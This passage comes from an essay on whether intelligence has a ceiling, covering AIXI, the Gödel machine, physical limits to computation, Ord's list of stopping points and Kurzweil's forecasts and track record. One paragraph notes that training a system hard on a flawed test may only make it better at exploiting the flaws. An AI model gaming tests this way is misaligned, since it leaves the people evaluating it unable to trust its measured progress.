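The weights depend on the programming language. If another language described world B in 3 bits and world A in 5, the agent that tries green first would have the highest score. The usual defence is that an interpreter lets any general-purpose language run programs written in any other, so the choice of language changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount. But a difference of only 100 bits changes a weight by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>. An agent can often correct a bad starting assumption by observing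 more, unless its first wrong move is fatal. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice may matter in practice. The designer also has to decide how much a distant reward counts compared with an immediate one, and no single answer is correct.

Another objection is that people care about one world, not about an average over all computable ones. A specialised program may beat AIXI on the tasks they care about. Researchers could restrict the measure to those tasks, but they would need further assumptions about which tasks to include.

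In Ord's summary, the AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently. He would therefore judge a system by what it achieves relative to the data, computing and built-in knowledge it uses. AIXI learns from very little data but needs infinite computing, so it would be excellent on data and hopeless on computing.

These objections affect which agents score highest, but they don't remove the maximum, because any weighted average of limited rewards has one. The maximum is therefore rather weak evidence about intelligence itself, since the type of measure Legg and Hutter chose would have an upper limit whatever minds are like.

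### Whether a maximum rules out an explosion

Hutter thinks that whether a maximum level of intelligence would rule out an intelligence explosion depends on how far below it people are. If they are far enough below, outsiders would see something like an explosion, even though the rise would eventually stop. If people are close to the maximum, machines with enormous computing power might be more intelligent than us without being incomprehensible. Hutter doubts that we are so close but cannot rule it out, partly because behaviour that once looked irrational has often turned out to be sensible given the person's goals.

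Hutter also suggests that near the top of the scale, two systems might have almost the same score, yet the slightly better one could win every contest between them and end up with all the resources. He compares this to races in which a split second decides who gets the prize, but admits that the analogy is weak. He thinks that rescaling a score *I* as 1/(1 − *I*) would probably produce an infinity only because of how intelligence is measured, just as the mean time between failures is infinite for a machine that never fails.

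Good's argument requires only that the maximum possible intelligence be far above human intelligence. Machines that reached the maximum could still differ in speed and in the information available to them. Hutter suggests that people could then follow what the machines did by recording it and playing it back slowly, provided people weren't too far below the maximum.

### Games that run out and mathematics that does not

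On some tasks, improvement ends. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn a strategy that never loses, and no amount of intelligence can do better against a perfect opponent. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and their program cannot lose. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses checkers as an example of a task on which performance cannot improve further.

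That is true only if performance means getting the best result against perfect play. Most opponents make mistakes, so one unbeatable program could win more games than another by leading them into more difficult positions. It could also play faster or use less memory.

Mathematics, by contrast, never runs out of problems. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic, and that a computer can list, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Mathematicians can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the larger set will still leave other truths unprovable, however many times they do this.

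The mathematician Gregory Chaitin drew on a simpler contest, in which the goal is to name the largest number you can with a program of limited length. In a well-known version, very simple machines start with a blank tape, and the winner is the one that runs for the most steps before stopping. Among machines with four internal states, the winner runs for 107 steps. With five states, it runs for 47,176,870, and researchers proved only in 2024 that no such machine does better. No program can compute the winning number for every size of machine, and any fixed set of axioms can establish only finitely many of these numbers. To keep going, mathematicians would eventually need new axioms as well as longer calculations. Chaitin used the contest as a model of evolution because it always leaves something harder to do.

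The Legg–Hutter measure includes tasks like these and still has a maximum, because it gives tasks less and less weight as they become more complicated. A system could therefore solve new problems forever while its score rose by ever smaller amounts. Whether it would still be improving depends on whether we count every problem it solves equally or give simpler ones more weight.

An endless supply of problems also doesn't mean that a system can keep getting better at solving them. Yampolskiy describes a proof by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney that there is a limit to what a program can gain by rewriting itself without outside information. If a program has rewritten itself a billion times, anyone with the first version could recreate the latest by running the first and counting the rewrites. The latest version therefore contains hardly any more information than the first version plus the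 number one billion, which takes only 30 bits to write down.

An AI cut off from new information could still become much better at using what it already knew. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to play chess at a superhuman level, starting from the rules. The rules already determine what perfect play is, but the program had to learn to find good moves in the time available. An isolated AI would still be unable to find out some facts, such as which disease was spreading outside.

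### A machine that waits for proof

A self-improving system that stops improving hasn't necessarily reached the best possible design. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and can also work on its own code. The first attempt might make it 20% faster and the second another 3%, and after a few more its method would find nothing left to change. A programmer using a different method might still double its speed.

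In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, which uses an unusually cautious method of self-improvement. It starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe its hardware, code, goal and what its designer knows about its surroundings. The machine makes a change only when the search finds a proof that the change would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. It can rewrite any part of itself this way, including the proof-searching program.

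If a Gödel machine stopped rewriting itself, an observer would learn only that it hadn't acted on a proof for some time. The next proof might be so long that the machine would need centuries to find it. Or a change might be useful even though the machine's axioms are too weak to prove that it is, as Gödel's theorem leads us to expect in at least some cases. A proof-based machine might even have a useful change ready and never make it, because making it tomorrow always looks as good as making it today. Yampolskiy lists this *procrastination paradox* among the obstacles to self-improvement.

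In a simple enough world, a machine that stopped improving itself might have proof that it could do no better. For example, a Gödel machine that played only noughts and crosses might prove that its strategy could not lose, and therefore that its results against a perfect opponent could not improve. Nobody can expect such a proof in a world like ours.

Relying on proof also makes it hard for a machine to trust its successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. A machine that replaced itself with a better one using the same system could not justify trusting its successor's proofs. It could more easily justify trusting a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

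Current AI systems that improve programs usually test changes instead of proving that they are useful. Testing allows many good changes that nobody could prove useful, but it also lets in mistakes that the tests don't detect. Yampolskiy worries that such mistakes could accumulate over many generations until the system failed or could no longer judge its successors.

### One kilogram at the limits of physics

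AIXI has unlimited time and memory, but any real system must be built from physical matter. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd asked what the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram, one-litre computer to do, whatever its design.

To perform an operation, a computer has to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, as when a bit changes from 0 to 1. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy *E* needs at least a time of πħ/2*E* to do this, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most

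2*E*/πħ

operations per second. Dividing the computer into parts that work at the same time doesn't raise the total. Each of a million equal parts would have a millionth of the energy and would work a million times more slowly.

By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. For that much energy, the bound is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* concludes that once a computer reaches the limits set by the constants of nature, no ingenuity can make it faster.

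Suppose that a kilogram of present hardware performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, which is close to the lower estimates that Hutter cites for a human brain. The bound is then about 119 doublings away. At two years per doubling, computers would take about 237 years to reach it, or just under four years if each doubling took half as long as the last. The starting figure is rough, but a thousandfold error would change the 237 years by only about 20.

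Engineers would almost certainly have to stop far short of the bound. To reach it, they would have to turn the whole kilogram into usable energy, as much as 21 million tonnes of TNT releases, and keep every part of it under control. By Lloyd's formulas, the contents would be at roughly 600 million degrees. An ordinary laptop leaves almost all its energy in the mass of its particles, and it uses billions of electrons to store a single bit because this makes it more reliable and easier to manufacture.

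Heat is a more immediate obstacle. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The table shows how this limits a one-kilogram computer that gives off a kilowatt of heat and erases a bit in every operation, again starting from 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second.

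| Ceiling | Operations per second | Doublings to reach it | Time at two years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kilowatt of heat at room temperature | 3.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 28 | 57 years |
| A billionth of Lloyd's bound | 5.4 × 10<sup>41</sup> | 89 | 178 years |
| Lloyd's bound | 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> | 119 | 237 years |

If each doubling took half as long as the last, the computer would pass all three ceilings within the same second. If every doubling took the same time, the choice of ceiling would make a difference of almost two centuries. The first ceiling isn't absolute, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, which erase nothing. In practice, however, the machine would make errors, and correcting them would produce unwanted information that it had to get rid of.

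Memory has a limit too. The number of bits a system can store depends on its entropy, a measure of how many different states it can be in. A kilogram of matter turned into very hot radiation in a one-litre box could store about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. That is far below the 10<sup>43</sup> bits mentioned earlier for a kilogram with a radius of one metre, because the earlier figure is a bound that no system can exceed, while this one is an estimate for radiation.

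Each of these bits could flip more than 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, or billions of times before light could cross the box. The parts of the computer would therefore have to work largely independently. Compressing the computer into a black hole would let its parts communicate much faster without changing the total number of operations, but its memory would shrink to about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits.

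Such a computer could run through all of the roughly 5 × 10<sup>44</sup> legal chess positions in about a millionth of a second, but it could store the correct result for fewer than one in ten trillion of them. Storing them all would take about 40 billion tonnes of these computers, roughly the mass of a small asteroid. This fits Hutter's remark that the universe may contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, though probably not for a perfect Go player. Genewein and colleagues say that a superintelligence will not play provably perfect chess, which seems right as a statement about engineering. They add that this may hardly matter, since programs already play extremely well with far less computing.

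More speed doesn't always bring much more ability. In the problems Walsh described, where each added item doubles the work, speeding a machine up from 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to Lloyd's bound would let it handle only 119 more items.

Once its computers were as good as physics allows, a civilization could add computing power only by using more matter. Because it could not expand faster than light, the matter within its reach would grow at most with the cube of the time it had been expanding. At that rate, each doubling would take 26% as long as the expansion had already lasted. After 1,000 years of expansion, the next doubling would take 260 years, and after 10,000 years it would take 2,600. Messages between the parts of a computer would also take longer as it grew, so one the size of a galaxy could hardly function as a single mind.

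### Slowing down long before the limits

Growth could slow while these limits were still far away. The world economy grew by more than 5% a year on average in the 1960s but by about 3% in the 2010s. It doubled roughly three times after 1960, and in earlier history three doublings had always brought faster growth. Growth slowed even though computers were far better than people at calculation throughout those decades and took over more and more of the work of designing new technology.

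One explanation is that progress depends on many things besides intelligence. Engineers also need mines, power stations, factories and scientific instruments, and many of these have little room left to improve. A good electric motor already turns about 90% of the energy it receives into motion, so even a perfect one would deliver only about 11% more. Long-distance messages already travel at close to the speed of light. Suppose progress depends equally on ten technologies, each improving by 5% a year. If six reach their limits, the average improvement falls to 2%, even though the other four still improve by 5%. On this view, machines that think better than people would remove one bottleneck, but others would soon limit progress.

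The argument is a good reason to doubt that the whole economy will suddenly start doubling every few weeks. It is weaker as an argument about AI, because AI can improve quickly while motors and power stations do not, as METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest. Economic growth has also slowed for other reasons, including slower population growth, and AI could make up for a shortage of researchers.

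Genewein and colleagues estimate how quickly this could happen, using the eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind Moore's law as their example. They reckon that the computing available for AI, adjusted for better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, companies could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within about 15 months, at no more than the original cost per researcher. Part of that growth comes from rising investment, which can't continue indefinitely, but without it the same increase would still take only about two years. The calculation covers only the researchers' thinking, not equipment or experiments.

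### From the best possible mind to the first one built

Ord lists six places where an intelligence explosion might stop, from the highest ceiling to the lowest:

- *Intelligence itself.* Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose a game whose rules favoured its opponent, and could not predict some chaotic systems.
- *The available resources.* The best algorithms on the best hardware can get only so much intelligence out of one solar system.
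- *The type of hardware.* The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- *The type of algorithm.* The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of the same computing than some other design would.
- *The training data.* Much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on its context, so a system may have no good way to learn it.
- *The starting system.* The first AI in the series may have limitations that stop the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

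AIXI is at the top of this list, and Lloyd's computer is just below it. Ord complains that many writers assume an intelligence explosion would reach the top, and so describe the resulting system as omniscient or perfectly rational. He thinks it might stop much lower, perhaps because the system became too large and complicated to improve. Yampolskiy similarly observes that a squirrel cannot understand how its own brain works. A self-improving AI might understand itself at first but lose that ability as it became more complex.

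Some of the lower ceilings might be temporary. A system that had reached the limits of silicon chips might invent another kind of hardware and start to improve again, if it was already intelligent enough to do so. An observer might then see several periods of growth separated by long pauses, and could easily mistake any pause for the end of growth.

It is also uncertain whether different self-improving systems would end up with the same design. Yampolskiy suggests that all successful ones would if intelligence has an upper limit. They would reach the same level of intelligence and then shorten their code to run faster, until each had the smallest program with that level of ability. He admits that this would fail if intelligence had no limit, if several equally short programs were equally good, or if the systems had developed for different surroundings. It would also fail if Ord is right that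 systems can get stuck at lower limits, because where each one stopped would depend on how it began.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. They think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least for large groups of systems working together, because developers can copy AI systems exactly, speed them up and let them share what they learn. They reserve the word "superintelligence" for something well above that level. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a problem with the technology of 2010, and in perhaps a tenth of the time.

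One possible obstacle is similar to Ord's ceiling on training data. Present systems learn mainly from what people have written, so they may be unable to form concepts that no person has had. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as present systems, but containing only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model would arrive at general relativity. If they are right, an AI that needed new concepts would have to get them from observation and experiment, at the speed the physical world allows. New theorems from AI systems don't settle whether AI can form new concepts, since a theorem can be new even if all its concepts are old.

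Another obstacle is that somebody has to be able to tell whether a new system is better than the last. This becomes harder when the systems surpass the people who set the tests, and training a system intensively on a flawed test may only make it better at exploiting the flaws. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether such obstacles would stop progress or only slow it. They are equally cautious about the physical and mathematical limits, which aren't enough to determine whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

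## Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating returns and enhanced humans

Kurzweil expects medicine to outpace ageing within about a decade. He also thinks superintelligent machines will not leave people behind, because people will have merged with them. He dates both forecasts using what he considers a law of history, that change has been accelerating since long before humans existed.

### One method after another

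Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, builds the law up in steps:

1. Evolution uses the results of each stage to produce the next. Kurzweil counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution, since engineers design new tools with the tools they already have.
2. Because the methods keep getting better, the rate of progress grows exponentially.
3. Any single method, which he calls a *paradigm*, has limited potential. It follows an S-shaped curve and levels off once engineers have got everything they can out of it.
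4. When one method runs out, another takes over, and the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially.
5. A technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money for its development, so the percentage rate of growth rises as well.

Kurzweil's main evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. These machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

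Suppose that each method improves performance a hundredfold over 20 years and then stalls. Five in a row would give a ten-billionfold improvement in a century, or about 26% a year, even though each one stalled. Sustaining that rate requires each new method to improve performance by as large a factor as the last. If each brought half the factor of the one before (100, 50, 25 and so on), five would still give about a ten-millionfold improvement, but the seventh would add only 56% and the eighth would reduce performance.

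### Whether there is always a successor

Five methods give only four cases of one method replacing another, which is a small sample for a law. Kurzweil expects another replacement because several candidates are always competing to be next. There often are several candidates, but that doesn't show that any of them will be good enough. Solomonoff made the same assumption about computing and admitted that it was a matter of faith.

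Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits built from molecules would then replace flat silicon chips. He considered carbon nanotubes the most promising material, but they have not replaced silicon. Chip makers kept shrinking transistors, more slowly than before, and put thousands of simple processors on one chip to work in parallel. Computing per dollar therefore kept growing without the new method that the law of accelerating returns requires, but the growth did not speed up. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI found that computing per dollar on graphics processors had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

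This matters a great deal for Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045, because he seems to have got the date largely by extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation would transform society, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. A thousand dollars is supposed to buy 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second in the early 2030s and, in Kurzweil's book, 10<sup>26</sup> by the mid-2040s. That is about 30 doublings in 13 years, or one every five months. At one doubling every two and a half years, hardware would improve less than fortyfold in the same period. AI developers can make up some of the difference by spending more and writing better software, but the hardware trend alone no longer supports the 2045 date.

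Handovers happen in other industries, sometimes after forecasters have declared a technology finished. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) used American oil as an example of growth that looked exponential for almost a century and then flattened into an S-curve. A few years later, shale drilling took the country's yearly output past its 1970 peak. Modis also noted that some series end because nobody wants the next step, as when buyers stopped asking for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. He expected computing to stop far short of the physical limits for the same reason, but demand for more computing has so far shown no sign of ending.

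### The countdown charts

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends the law of accelerating returns from computers to the whole of history. He plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The first cells came two billion years after life began, while the Web came 14 years after the personal computer. He concludes that the rate of fundamental change doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate.

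Kurzweil's arithmetic overstates how much progress his forecast implies. He says that a century of progress at today's speed will take only 25 years, which works only if progress runs throughout each decade at the speed it should reach at the decade's end. The first decade then supplies 20 years of progress, the second 40, and half of the third another 40. If the speed rises smoothly instead, a century of progress takes about 30 years, and the twenty-first century brings fewer than 15,000 years' worth. A much bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress.

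A more serious problem is that the chart doesn't show exponential growth. Both of its axes are logarithmic, and the events fall on a roughly straight line, so the wait for the next event shrinks in proportion to the time left before the present. If the line continued, infinitely many events would occur just before the date from which the chart counts back. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis of the same series, therefore describes it with a hyperbolic curve, which has a vertical asymptote.

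A straight line of this kind can also come from the way people remember. Someone might list the most important event of about ten years ago, then of a hundred years ago, a thousand, ten thousand and so on. The wait from each event to the next would then be nine-tenths of the earlier event's distance from the present, and the points would lie on a straight line whatever actually happened. Someone who made such a list in 1500 would have found history speeding up as it approached 1500. Modis raises this possibility himself, in an afterthought about a friend who wanted to add Facebook to his list.

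Bias in memory cannot explain all of the apparent acceleration. Life on Earth consisted of single cells for most of its history, and people farmed for thousands of years before they built steam engines. But a forecast for 2045 depends on the most recent data points, where the bias is worst.

Kurzweil replies that his selection of events doesn't matter, because fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same acceleration. Modis, who collected most of this material, is much less confident in it. Only twelve of his fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he filled them in himself. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the entire period. Hutter also warns readers about how Kurzweil selects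 data for his plots.

### Modis's single S-curve

Modis grouped the 302 events on his lists into 28 milestones. To measure how much change each milestone brought, he assumed that all of them were equally important and that importance equals the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If the next milestone comes in half the time, the current one therefore counts as twice as much change. An exponential curve and an S-curve both fitted the resulting values, the S-curve slightly better, but they gave very different dates for future milestones.

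| Next milestones | On an S-curve | On an exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

By 2022 the exponential version would have produced a milestone every six days. Twenty years after his original forecast, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the first three milestones on the exponential schedule had not appeared. He suggested that advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering might together form the milestone due in about 2033.

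This result counts against the exponential fit to Modis's data, but Kurzweil could dispute which events count as milestones equal to the invention of agriculture. An advocate of acceleration might nominate gene editing or the language models of the early 2020s. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) still assumes that the milestones are equally important and again fits both curves to them, this time treating the values as a measure of complexity.

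Modis has a better argument against the idea that new methods can follow one another forever. He says Kurzweil overlooks that a series of small S-curves can form a large S-curve. In Modis's model, the small curves near the middle of the large one last longest, and those towards either end are shorter. When technologies replace one another more and more quickly, which Kurzweil takes as a sign of acceleration, Modis may therefore conclude that the field has passed its midpoint and is nearing its limit.

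His own forecasts show how hard it is to find the ceiling of such a curve in advance. In 2012 he used the shrinking intervals between versions of Microsoft Windows to estimate that the technology was between two-thirds and four-fifths exhausted. But Windows 10 went longer without being replaced than any version he had counted. He expected Internet use to stop growing for a decade, but it kept spreading, and about two-thirds of people were online by 2024. He also thought transistor counts would rise at most eightfold from their 2012 level, but ten years later the best chips had more than 30 times as many transistors as the new Intel processor on his chart.

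Kurzweil accepts that exponential growth eventually levels off. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who doubts the forecast, acknowledges in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil accepts this. The two sides disagree about how far growth can go before it levels off.

### The six epochs and the ceiling at the end

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, according to where information accumulates:

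| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | in the structure of atoms |
| 2. Biology | in DNA |
| 3. Brains | in patterns of nerve cells |
| 4. Technology | in designs for hardware and software |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | in a human-machine civilization |
| 6. The universe wakes up | in matter and energy generally |

He places the present in the fourth epoch and the singularity at the start of the fifth. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he says the acceleration would continue until machine intelligence comes close to "saturating" the matter and energy in our part of the universe, meaning it uses them for computation about as well as physics allows. Near that limit, the civilization could keep growing only by spreading outward, and its expansion would soon reach the maximum speed at which information can travel.

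Kurzweil therefore predicts a local ceiling, although readers usually remember him for endless acceleration. Under the law of accelerating returns, a better method replaces each worn-out one, but once matter computes as well as it can, no better method remains. From then on, the speed of light limits the civilization's expansion, so its percentage growth falls every year. Kurzweil hopes for a way around the speed of light, but he calls this highly speculative. Finding one would only bring forward a second ceiling, because he expects the whole universe to become saturated eventually. He calls that the universe's destiny and doesn't say what would be left to improve afterwards.

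### What he predicts for people

Kurzweil's predictions for human beings rely on several different mechanisms, and they could fail separately.

| Prediction | Date | What is supposed to bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the human level | 2029 | hardware as powerful as the brain, with software modelled on brain scans |
| Life extension that outpaces ageing | early 2030s | biotechnology and AI-designed drugs, then microscopic robots that repair the body |
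| Devices throughout the brain | 2030s | microscopic robots that enter through the blood vessels and link the brain to outside computers |
| A merger with AI | 2045 | yearly growth of the artificial part of the mind |

He has held to the 2029 and 2045 dates for about twenty years. In quotations collected in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he says that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 merging with AI will multiply our effective intelligence a billionfold. The date for life extension and the plan for linking brains to outside computers appear in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and in interviews about it. The sequel puts the gain from merging at millions of times our biological computing power. The two figures differ by a factor of about a thousand, so neither is a reliable measurement.

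AI has already developed by a different route from the one Kurzweil expected. In 2005 he predicted that by the mid-2020s researchers would understand how every region of the brain works and have working software models of human intelligence. Neuroscientists are still far from that understanding. The AI systems of the 2020s learned mostly from text, and they are much closer to fulfilling his 2029 prediction than most people would have guessed in 2005. He seems to have been closer to right about the date than about the method. The method matters more for his other three predictions, because they require working devices and treatments inside living people.

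### How his earlier predictions turned out

In an interview published by Fortune (2017), Kurzweil said that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 had been correct and that 78% had been correct to the year. These figures come from his own 2010 review of the predictions, which he had made in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* a decade before 2009. *How My Predictions Are Faring* reports that he judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* discusses an earlier count in which he had marked 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and another 13 essentially correct, or 94% in all.

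Outside assessors were much harsher. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the predictions and published the results as *Assessing Kurzweil*. He later repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, with 34 volunteers who made 3,078 separate judgements of 105 predictions. The percentages for that round appear in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

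| Predictions for | Who graded them | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 14% |
| 2009 | nine assessors | 42% | 46% |
| 2009 | a second group of volunteers | 30% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 assessors | 24% | 67% |

(The assessors could also answer that they were unable to decide.)

An author is likely to grade his own predictions generously, but Kurzweil's and Armstrong's gradings also differ for other reasons. They divided the text into predictions differently, as a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed. If a passage makes three independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being true, a grader who marks them separately expects a score of 80%, while one who requires all three to be right expects about 51%. Kurzweil also wrote his predictions in the present tense. A sentence saying that people do something in 2009 could mean that everyone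 does it, that many do, or that somebody somewhere does, in which case a laboratory prototype is enough to make it true.

None of these percentages measures skill very well. They give an easy prediction from 1999, such as smaller computers, the same weight as a hard one, such as convincing virtual touch. Related predictions also tend to fail together. One wrong idea about virtual reality made several of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 wrong, including phone calls with lifelike three-dimensional images and a virtual environment that people could feel all over their bodies.

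Even so, I think the drop between the two dates is informative. Kurzweil says forecasters expect too much in the short term and too little in the long term because they ignore exponential growth. His own record shows the opposite, since he did worse at twenty years than at ten, mostly because he expected too much. Many of his failed predictions were late rather than impossible. He told Fortune he had been wrong to expect self-driving cars by 2009, and the public could ride in driverless cars in Phoenix from 2020. Being late is a serious fault in his case, because he took up forecasting after concluding that inventions fail mainly because of bad timing.

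One forecast from 2003 shows both Kurzweil's strength and his weakness. At a conference, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, said that in fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that such drugs would be available in five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells. The American regulator approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, 18 years later, so Kurzweil's date was much closer than Watson's. But semaglutide works by reducing appetite, not by letting people eat as much as they like without gaining weight, and it doesn't block the gene he named.

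### Devices in the brain

Surgeons have connected human brains to computers, though with nothing like the billions of tiny robots that Kurzweil imagines in the brain's capillaries. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a man of 45 who had lost intelligible speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling muscles. They implanted 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. As he tried to talk, a computer turned the signals into text with 97.5% accuracy from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. He conversed at about 32 words a minute, roughly a fifth of normal speed. In 2025 the same group turned his signals directly into a synthetic voice almost without delay, and listeners understood about 60% of the words.

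Elon Musk's company Neuralink gave its first patient an implant with 1,024 electrodes in January 2024. The patient, who was paralysed from the shoulders down, learned to move a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second, close to the roughly 10 that the company's engineers reached with a mouse. Twelve people had the implant by September 2025. A device from a rival company, Synchron, is closer to Kurzweil's route because it reaches the brain through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. It has only 16 electrodes, and the ten patients in its early trials could do little more than select and click.

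These devices restore abilities lost to injury or disease. Almost all of the information flows from the brain to a machine, and none of the patients can think faster or remember more than before. More electrodes would not necessarily change this. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2025 that people take in information from their senses at around a billion bits per second but think and act at only about 10, whether they are typing, playing video games or solving a Rubik's cube. If they are right, a healthy person with a faster connection would still be limited by the speed of their own brain. Kurzweil's plan avoids this limit only if the added hardware does the thinking itself.

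### Outpacing ageing

Kurzweil's idea of life extension is often called *longevity escape velocity*, the point at which medical progress adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Reaching it wouldn't make anyone immortal, since accidents would still happen, and Kurzweil distinguishes living as long as we want from living forever.

The requirement is easier to judge in terms of death rates. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If it stayed at 1% instead, the person would live another century on average. To hold the risk steady as people age, medicine would have to halve the death rate at every age every eight years, which means cutting it by about 8% a year. In rich countries, death rates have usually fallen by 1% or 2% a year.

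In 2024, S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues published a study of deaths between 1990 and 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They reported that the rise in life expectancy had slowed almost everywhere. Hardly any population had sustained a rise of three years per decade, a rate they counted as radical life extension, though it is less than a third of what escape velocity requires. They thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women or 5% of men would live to 100 unless someone found a way to slow ageing. In 2025, José Andrade and colleagues applied six forecasting methods to 23 rich countries and found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average. Kurzweil had expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019, when it was about 79 in the United States.

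Demographers extrapolate from a period in which nobody had a treatment that slowed human ageing, so their figures cannot rule out the effects of one. Kurzweil would say that public health and heart medicine are exhausted methods, and that his law predicts a slowdown just before a new method takes over. But no treatment has yet been shown to lengthen healthy people's lives by slowing ageing, and testing one takes time because researchers have to wait for people to grow older. Kurzweil hopes that AI will replace much of this waiting with simulated trials. Even if it eventually does, regulators and doctors would have to trust the simulations within a few years for his date to hold.

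### Enhancement or replacement

Hutter considers the combination of brain and computer temporary, even if the devices work and people live long enough to use them. He accepts that a brain joined to a growing computer could take part in an intelligence explosion, but he points out that all the growth would happen in the artificial part. The biological brain has a limited capacity and would eventually become unnecessary. In his view, the combination ends when the connection stops being useful or when the person has become, in effect, software.

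Kurzweil accepts that machine intelligence would come to dominate enhanced human brains. He writes that biological intelligence is effectively fixed, while the machine intelligence in our brains at least doubles in power each year. If the two parts start equal, the biological share falls below a thousandth after ten years and to about a millionth after twenty. After eighty years the artificial part is about a trillion trillion times as powerful, which roughly matches his forecast for the end of the century. He still calls the result human because, in his view, the civilization grows out of ours, the machines derive from biological designs, and our species' defining trait is trying to go beyond its limits.

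We can tell whether a machine has enhanced a person or replaced her by asking what would change if the biological part of the combined mind stopped working. If the mind would lose its aims, its memories or its reasons for choosing one thing over another, the person is still there and the machine has enhanced her. If nobody would notice a difference, she has been replaced, however gradually. This is a better test than the machine's share of the computing power. An accountant's computer already does nearly all her arithmetic, but nobody says it has replaced her, because she chooses what to calculate and why.

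Kurzweil believes that a person is a pattern of information, since the particles in a body change within weeks while the pattern continues. On that view, losing the biological brain needn't matter if the machine has taken over its pattern. But replacing particles leaves the pattern more or less unchanged, whereas merging with a machine adds a vastly larger one. Whether the old pattern survives depends on what the new part does with it. Even if the machine's power doubled every year, it might preserve the person's memories and concerns and build on them, or it might store them and rarely consult them.

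Kurzweil expects some people to choose to stay unenhanced, and thinks that machines would look after them using a trivial part of the machines' capacity. Those people would not be improving. The people who did merge with machines could also stop improving, if intelligence saturated the universe and left no limit that anyone could pass. Because Kurzweil defines being human as trying to go beyond our limits, his human-machine civilization would then lose the activity that made it human.

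## What it could mean for a person or species to be fully enhanced

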